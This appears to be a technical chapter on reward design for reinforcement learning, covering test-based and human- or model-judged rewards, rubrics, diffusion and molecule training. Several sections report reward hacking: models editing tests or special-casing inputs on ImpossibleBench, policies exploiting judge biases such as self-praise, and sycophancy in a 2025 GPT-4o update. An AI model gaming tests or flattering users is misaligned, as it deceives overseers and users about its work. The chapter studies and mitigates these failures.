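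### Passing tests and acceptance by maintainers

Software maintainers also care whether a change is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its changes passed the tests written by the original human authors 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the changes. Four had passed all the tests, but none was ready to merge into the project. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

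In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

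After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught them. Others had poor code quality, which the tests did not measure. If the reward comes only from such tests, the model is not directly trained to improve code quality.

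The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards.

Even acceptance is an incomplete measure of a change's quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human changes in the same projects.

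Agents also write tests, which developers might reuse as rewards. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 agent-written changes to test files and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks of the program's behaviour. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied agents' fixes for performance problems, most of the merged tests also passed on the unfixed code. A simple safeguard is to run each new test on the old code and discard it if it passes.

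### Tests that contradict the task

It is often unclear whether a program passed its tests by solving the task or by exploiting flaws in the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering tests from two programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. If the task were to compute a median, for example, the expected answer for [1, 3, 2, 5] might be changed from 2.5 to 3. A program that computes the median correctly would then fail, so any program that passes must violate the instructions.

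The instructions told models to prioritise the written task over the tests, and to stop and report faulty tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the altered tasks based on SWE-bench, which required work across many files, but only 2.9% of comparable tasks based on short, self-contained problems. The shortcuts included editing the tests, recognising particular test inputs and interfering with how results were compared. The models date from 2025, and cheating rates have changed since.

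Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce this behaviour. On one set of short problems, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also made models less successful on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance but prevented only the shortcuts that involve editing them. On one set of SWE-bench tasks, giving models the option to stop and flag the problem for a person lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

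These experiments tested finished models, so they do not show what caused the behaviour, but they suggest that a contradictory test could reinforce shortcuts during training. A program that followed the instructions would always score 0, and one that used a shortcut would score 1. If one program in a group of eight used a shortcut, GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65. The broken tasks that OpenAI found could therefore do more harm in a training set than in a benchmark, where they only distort a score.

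### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that training on random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewards for incorrect answers could also produce gains. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

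A random reward has a J of zero, so the earlier analysis predicts no learning. Shao and colleagues suggest that the clipping in the training method strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third group found gains in other model families too and attributed them to the strength of the starting model.

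Clay and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on both the starting model and the range of training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied conversations. The mathematics prompts improved the model's mathematics, while the conversations barely changed its score on one mathematics benchmark and lowered it on another.

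A repeat of the experiment used OLMo 3, which has no comparable bias towards mathematics. With broad prompts, a version that had already learned from demonstrations collapsed on every test after about 400 steps. With narrow prompts, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge and instruction-following changed little.

Clay and colleagues reason that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so random rewards reinforce them most often. On a narrow set of repeated prompts, this makes the model more certain of what it already tends to do, which helps only if that tendency is good. The argument seems incomplete, because once training subtracts the mean reward, a random score lowers the probability of a common answer as often as it raises it. Something else, such as clipping, would have to favour common answers. The two prompt sets also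 differed in subject and in how often each prompt was repeated, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the range of prompts.

A higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the reward was good. In the MATH-500 experiment, the correct reward raised the score by only 7.7 points more than a random one did. Developers can measure this difference for their own reward by repeating the training run with random rewards. They should also test a second model family and use problems published after the models' training data was collected, because gains on problems a model has already seen may come from memorisation.

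## Rewards from human and model judgement

Tests can show that a program returns the right median, but not that another programmer will find it easy to read. Many other requirements are also hard to define precisely enough for a program to check, yet people can usually recognise a faithful summary or a tactful reply, even if they could not write one. Lambert's RLHF Book traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to such hard-to-specify problems. In RLHF, people judge a limited number of outputs, and a reward model fitted to their judgements scores everything the policy writes during training.

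### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Raters usually choose the better of two outputs, because they may agree on which is better while disagreeing about what deserves 7 out of 10. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer, which returns token probabilities, with one that returns a single number r. They then fit it with the same Bradley–Terry formula as in DPO. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice:

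−ln σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Suppose reviewers choose median program A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons. The average loss is 0.69 if both programs get the same score and 0.65 if A scores 3 higher. It is lowest, at 0.50, when A scores ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 higher, because the predicted preference then matches the observed 80%. If reviewers also choose C over A 60% of the time, training puts C's score ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 above A's. The model then predicts that reviewers would choose C over B 86% of the time, although nobody has compared those two.

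Each output gets one score for all raters, so the model treats disagreement as random noise. Suppose 60% of reviewers always prefer short programs and 40% always prefer heavily commented ones. The fitted difference in score is 0.41, the same as if every reviewer chose short programs 60% of the time. A policy that maximised this reward without a penalty would write only short programs, and the other 40% of reviewers would never get the programs they prefer.

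A single score also cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose a third of reviewers rank three programs in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three programs the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

### The first large comparisons with imitation

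Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Some models only learned to imitate summaries written by the posters. The researchers trained others further using PPO, with a KL penalty, to maximise the score from a reward model fitted to human comparisons of summaries. They released about 65,000 of these comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to the posters' summaries 61% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times as large, the figure was 43%.

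Part of the gain came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

The experiment does not compare the two methods at equal cost. The imitation models learned from what Reddit users had already written, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. High-quality demonstrations might have narrowed the gap, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent set.

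*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general requests, producing the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. For each reward-model prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs, which gave up to 36 pairs. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled these pairs together as separate examples, so they put all the pairs from each prompt into the same update.

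Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, its starting point, 85% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation 73% of the time. The second comparison better measures what the reward added, although InstructGPT had also learned from far more human judgements than the imitation model.

These preferences came from a small group of contractors, who agreed with each other in 73% of comparisons. To test whether the reward model had learned only their tastes, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four, leaving out a different group each time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by people left out. The small drop suggests that the contractors had similar tastes, but the result may not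 hold for people unlike them.

When ChatGPT became popular in 2023, RLHF was the main focus of interest in post-training. According to the RLHF Book, RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and developers use it mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Language models now also do some of the judging. Pan and colleagues note that this greatly reduces the cost of annotation but introduces the judging models' biases.

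### What judges reward besides quality

Reward models can exaggerate human tastes, such as a preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 63% of the time. The bias towards length remained even though the researchers had limited the human summaries in their data to between 24 and 48 tokens to reduce the effect of length.

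A confident tone can also raise scores. Crowd workers rated imitations of ChatGPT highly, probably in part because the imitations had copied its authoritative tone. Model judges have further biases. Pan and colleagues list tendencies to favour the model's own text and to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Developers can detect the position bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders.

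In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of an output. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to a judge. One language model scored each answer normally, and another added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a blessing. They trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time, on medical conversations and on instruction-following.

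The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, training without an added bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when the rewarded feature tended to occur in good answers at the start of training, probably because rewards for quality then strengthened that feature too.

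A benchmark scored by a judge may not reveal this kind of damage. After instruction-following training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the bonus raised the score from 8.5 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewarded the habits the model had learned. However, a bonus of 0.5 is large, and a model may take longer to exploit natural biases.

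### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

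OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

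| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measurements did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list of concerns, and some focused on tone and style |

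OpenAI released the update because users responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both largely measured whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, introduce an optional early-testing phase, and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release. In its first account, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in user feedback. Neither account includes measurements of how well these remedies worked. OpenAI also did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem that signal caused.

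### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of smaller judgements. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models on medicine and science. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, another language model scored each answer from the model being trained against these criteria.

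One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. Suppose one model gives the safe dose with a brief reason, while another works through the formula in detail and recommends giving all 780 mEq at once.

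| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Brief, safe answer | Detailed, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to correct only partially | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | No | Calculation only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
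| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, 5.3. The safe answer gets 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. A strict grader gives the unsafe answer 2.0/5.3 = 0.38. A lenient grader that accepts the calculation without the adjusted dose gives it 2.7/5.3 = 0.51, so the unsafe answer scores higher than the safe one. A gate on the dose, as described earlier for combining criteria, would prevent this.

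Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, although a weighted sum is easier to inspect. They used the single-mark version to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested the model on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
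| Reward is a mark from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Reward is a mark for agreement with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and evaluation, so part of the improvement may reflect a better fit to that grader. Training with science rubrics also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, by up to 7% in relative terms over training with rubric-free marks. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so its scores depend much less on a grader's judgement.

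Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone.

### When the grader is too lenient

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how often training exploits a grader's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three frontier models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied and counted those that all three frontier models rejected.

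| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of them, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items should therefore help with either grader, but many mistakes would remain.

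A better grader costs more, so *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o-mini as the grader and changed the rubric during training. Each step left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, with the same selection for every answer in a group so that the scores remained comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing at steps that omit that criterion. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, graded answers to unfamiliar questions.

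When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on science rubrics with half of the criteria dropped, Claude gave it an average score of 57.4% over the last 200 of 600 steps, compared with 50.4% without dropout. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without. But dropout only slowed the decline in the science scores. The science run without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200, so stopping it there would have produced a better model than training for all 600 steps with dropout.

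To stop training at the right time, developers need to know when quality has peaked. The cheap grader's score doesn't show this because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and then measure how much the probability of those answers under the policy falls when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric describes without being shown it. In all four runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point at which the frontier models' scores peaked.

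### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfectly accurate grader would reward only what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after medical training that used GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Frontier models using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model's answer for 78.4% of prompts.

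On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checking facts or avoiding faults. This imbalance probably contributed, because a model can gain points by adding material and loses little when some of it is wrong. The evidence is only correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the model with reweighted rubrics. The judgements made without rubrics also came from language models, which have their own biases.

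Adding criteria about faults helps only if they describe the mistakes the policy makes. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics could not predict those mistakes.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for those mistakes before training begins. One language model writes an answer that has a serious fault but should still satisfy the whole rubric. If the grader gives it full marks and another model confirms the fault, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia, and the revised rubric also checks the continent.

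On pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best earlier method. When the answers in the loop were not written to target gaps in the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can find only faults that its own models can detect, so it will not penalise factual errors that those models also make.

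### Closeness to a reference answer

When demonstrations already exist, they can serve as a standard for scoring the model's own outputs. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, reward a model for writing answers close in meaning to a human one. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If u is the vector for the model's answer and v the vector for the human answer, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

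reward = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The reward is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. With u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the reward is 24/25 = 0.96. Unlike imitation, this reward gives credit for a good paraphrase.

Training Qwen2.5-7B with this similarity reward on one set of 100,000 demonstrations gave it a win rate of 26.3% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests. The win rate was 21.0% with ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations and 30.7% with imitation followed by training with the reward. Results on other tests were mixed. The figures below come from a different set of demonstrations and an embedding model with 8 billion parameters.

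| Test and model | Before | Imitation | Similarity reward | Imitation, then similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 64.6 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-32B | 48.2 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| General knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 24.8 |

Imitation changed the models more, improving their programming but worsening their mathematics and general knowledge. This fits earlier evidence that training on a model's own samples causes less forgetting. However, the comparison is not fully controlled, because the two methods used different software and learning rates.

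Similarity is a poor measure of small but important differences. If the reference is median program A, an embedding model may give the faulty program B almost full marks, because the two share nearly all their text. The reward is also highest for a copy of the reference, so a better answer can't score higher than the reference itself.

Stiennon and colleagues found a related problem with the word-overlap score ROUGE. Its rankings matched human raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from their imitation-trained models. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, for pairs from a feedback-trained model, whose summaries people often preferred to the reference summaries.

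## Rewards for images, molecules and robot actions

Developers need the probability of each output to compute a policy gradient. For text, they multiply the token probabilities. But a diffusion model has no practical formula for the probability of a finished image, because countless denoising paths could lead to it.

### Denoising steps as actions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as an action. At every step, the network takes in the prompt and the current noisy image and predicts a slightly cleaner one. The software then adds a little random noise to the prediction. The next image x therefore follows a normal distribution around the prediction μ, with a known standard deviation σ, and its log probability is

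ln π(x) = −(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

summed over all the numbers that make up the image.

Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one of these numbers, σ is 0.10 and the random draw gives 0.58. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the prediction is 0.08/0.01 = +8. Training moves the prediction up towards 0.58 if the finished image scores above average, and down if it scores below average. Only the finished image gets a score, and all the steps share it, as all the tokens in an output share one score under GRPO.

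Black and colleagues applied their method, DDPO, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps per image. One reward was the size of the image as a compressed JPEG file. Captions rarely mention file size, so a model cannot learn it by imitating captioned pictures, and users cannot ask for it in a prompt. The researchers compared DDPO with a form of imitation in which the model copies its own samples, giving more weight to those that score well. DDPO did clearly better on every reward they compared. Sampling fresh images more often helped the imitation method up to a point, but it still scored lower than DDPO. One likely reason is that the imitation loss for diffusion models only bounds the log probability of an image, whereas DDPO uses the exact probability of each denoising step.

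Training on many prompts also helped with prompts the model had always failed. The original model never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. It improved on that prompt because it learned from prompts about other animals and activities.

### Adding randomness to flow models

Many newer image generators use flow matching. During training, the network receives a mix of a real image x₀ and noise x₁, in the proportions 1 − t and t, and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards. The steps after that starting point are deterministic, so the model cannot try different actions from the same point, and the probability ratios that PPO and GRPO need are hard to compute.

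Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, made each step random without changing the overall distribution of images. For a step of length h, their rule is

next image = x − h × v − (σ²h / 2t) × n + σ√h × ε

Here v is the predicted direction, n is the network's estimate of the noise in the image, and ε is fresh random noise. The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third removes a little more noise, and the fourth adds new noise to replace it. For example, if t = 0.5 and σ√h = 0.1, the standard deviation of the old noise shrinks from 0.50 to 0.49. The total variance of the noise is then 0.49² + 0.1² = 0.2501, almost the same as the original 0.25.

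Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on groups of 24 images per prompt. They used 10 steps per image during training instead of the 40 used afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast. The 10-step images were visibly worse, but GRPO only requires a comparison of the images within each group.

Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, a test in which a detector checks the objects in an image, from 63% to 95%. On prompts about the position of objects, accuracy rose from 24% to 99%. The model had trained on prompts for two to four objects, but its counting also improved on prompts for five or six, where accuracy rose from 13% to 48%. Flow-GRPO also did much better than training the model to imitate the best image in each group.

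This approach is still in use. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes denoising as a decision process with a reward at the last step, and *AdaGRPO* (2026) builds on the conversion to random steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) trains flow models without that conversion, which preserves their efficient sampling. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) is about giving each denoising step its own share of the credit.

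### Gradients from the reward itself

A policy gradient uses only the reward's value. But many image scorers are neural networks, whose gradients measure how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which passes these gradients back through the image decoder and the denoising steps to the diffusion model's parameters.

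Suppose the score for a single number x is −(x − 0.8)². At x = 0.58, the slope is +0.44, so one sample is enough to show that x should increase. A policy gradient would use only the score, −0.048, and would have to compare it with the scores of other samples to determine which way to move x.

The direct method needs a differentiable reward and a differentiable sampler. Adding noise to a prediction is differentiable because a small change in the prediction changes the result by the same amount. Choosing a token is not differentiable, because a small change in the parameters either leaves the token unchanged or replaces it with another.

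| Reward | Direct gradient | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score from a neural network | Yes | Yes |
| Size of a JPEG file | Only with a differentiable substitute | Yes |
| Number of objects that a detector finds | Only with a differentiable substitute | Yes |
| Success in an ordinary robot simulator | Usually not | Yes |

According to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than policy-gradient methods. Sending gradients through every step takes a lot of computation, so one version of DRaFT sends them through only the last few.

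The same efficiency can make a scorer's faults easier to exploit. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise an aesthetic score. DRaFT and a similar method reached high scores, but their images matched the prompts much less well and became much less varied. DDPO did not reach a comparable score, so a fair comparison has to measure prompt match and variety at equal scores as well as at the end of training.

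Kang and colleagues estimate the finished image from a partly denoised one, score that estimate and use the gradient of the score to improve a single denoising step. They also add a KL penalty and give less weight to early steps, where the estimate is least reliable. They report that the method reached higher target scores while preserving variety.

### What image rewards miss

An image reward can be accurate but incomplete. When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, the model eventually produced pure noise. Noise is hard to compress, so the measurement was correct, but the reward did not require the image to show anything.

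A scorer can also give high rewards to images that don't match the prompt. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, described each image, and the reward was higher if the description matched the prompt. The image model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

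Black and colleagues had no general remedy, so they chose the last version of each model before its images deteriorated. They also cited earlier evidence that a KL penalty might help no more than stopping training early. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models with and without the penalty, then using other scorers to rate their images for a varied set of prompts.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Image quality (DeQA) | Human preference (ImageReward) |
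|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Correct objects | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Correct objects | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Correct written text | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Correct written text | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the object reward, the runs with and without the penalty reached the same accuracy, but only the run without it lost much image quality. The penalty therefore did more than early stopping would have, although training with it took longer.

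Without the penalty, training on PickScore made the images converge on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The table does not show this loss of variety because the scorers rate one image at a time. The scorers may also share PickScore's biases, since several were trained on similar human judgements. The penalty prevented the collapse, but Liu and colleagues still saw reward hacking on some prompts.

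### Designing molecules for a predicted effect

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text. In the common SMILES notation, for example, ethanol is "CCO". A language model can therefore learn to generate molecules by imitating a database of known compounds. Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017) did this in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a system called REINVENT. They trained a network on about 1.5 million compounds and then tuned a copy of it to a scoring function S. For each molecule y that the copy generates, the loss is

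( ln π₀(y) + k × S(y) − ln π(y) )²

where π₀ is the original network and k sets the strength of the score. On the model's own samples, the average gradient of this loss has the same direction as a policy gradient with a KL penalty of β = 1/k. The optimum is therefore the familiar one, with each molecule's starting probability multiplied by exp(k × S) and rescaled. At k = 7, a molecule with a score of 1 becomes about 1,100 times as probable relative to one with a score of 0.

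In one experiment, a classifier scored each generated molecule by predicting whether it would act on a dopamine receptor. After the generator was tuned, the classifier predicted that more than 95% of its molecules would be active. Laboratories had already found some of these molecules to be active, and neither the generator nor the classifier had seen those ones in training. Most of the others were only predicted to be active.

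Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested such predictions in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*. They split the known measurements for a protein in half and trained a classifier on the first half to serve as the reward. They also trained two control classifiers, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. During optimisation, the reward rose further than the control scores. The extra gain therefore came from peculiarities of the reward classifier and its training data. The effect also appeared with a genetic algorithm, which searches without training a generator, so it was not specific to policy gradients.

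Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed part of this interpretation in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*. They found that the problem came from the classifiers, not the search, and that with more suitable classifiers the generated molecules scored well on the controls too. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by improving the scorer. But control classifiers also only make predictions, and several classifiers can make the same mistake about a molecule unlike any in their training data.

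### From a score to a laboratory

A drug designer needs a molecule that works in the body and that chemists can make. Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, used synthesis-planning software to check molecules from several generators. The software found no workable route to many of the high-scoring molecules.

Developers now handle this in several ways, the simplest of which is to add a score that estimates how easy a molecule is to make from how common its fragments are in known compounds. A stricter check is to run synthesis-planning software on each candidate. Other generators build molecules only from purchasable ingredients and known reactions, so every output comes with a proposed synthesis route. Later versions of REINVENT combine many such scores and can stop rewarding a molecular core that has already appeared too often, which limits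 the loss of variety. All of these checks are computational, and a planned reaction may still fail in practice.

Laboratory tests are too slow to provide the reward for every sample. If a training run scores 100,000 molecules and a laboratory can make and test 50 a month, testing them all would take about 167 years. Developers therefore optimise a predicted score, make and test a few of the resulting molecules, and use the measurements to improve the next scorer.

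Zhavoronkov, Ivanenkov and colleagues (2019) reported one such selection in *Deep Learning Enables Rapid Identification of Potent DDR1 Kinase Inhibitors*. They made six of the molecules their generator had designed. Four were active in biochemical tests, and two of these worked in cells. The researchers tested one in mice, where its absorption and persistence in the body were favourable. These results are much stronger evidence than a high predicted score, but people chose the six from a far larger set, so the results do not show how often the generator's molecules work.

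Even a molecule that works in a test tube may be harmful or ineffective in patients. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease. In a 2025 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 with the placebo. The trial mainly tested safety, and a larger one would have to confirm the benefit. It took years to test even partially whether the drug is safe and effective in patients, while the median tests check a program in a fraction of a second.

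### Imitation and reward in robots

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and returns a robot movement. OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, divides the range of each number in a movement command into 256 intervals and represents each interval as a token. Developers can therefore train it with the same policy gradients as a language model. Other robot models generate movements by denoising. For these, *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) places each movement's denoising steps inside the longer sequence of movements that makes up the task.

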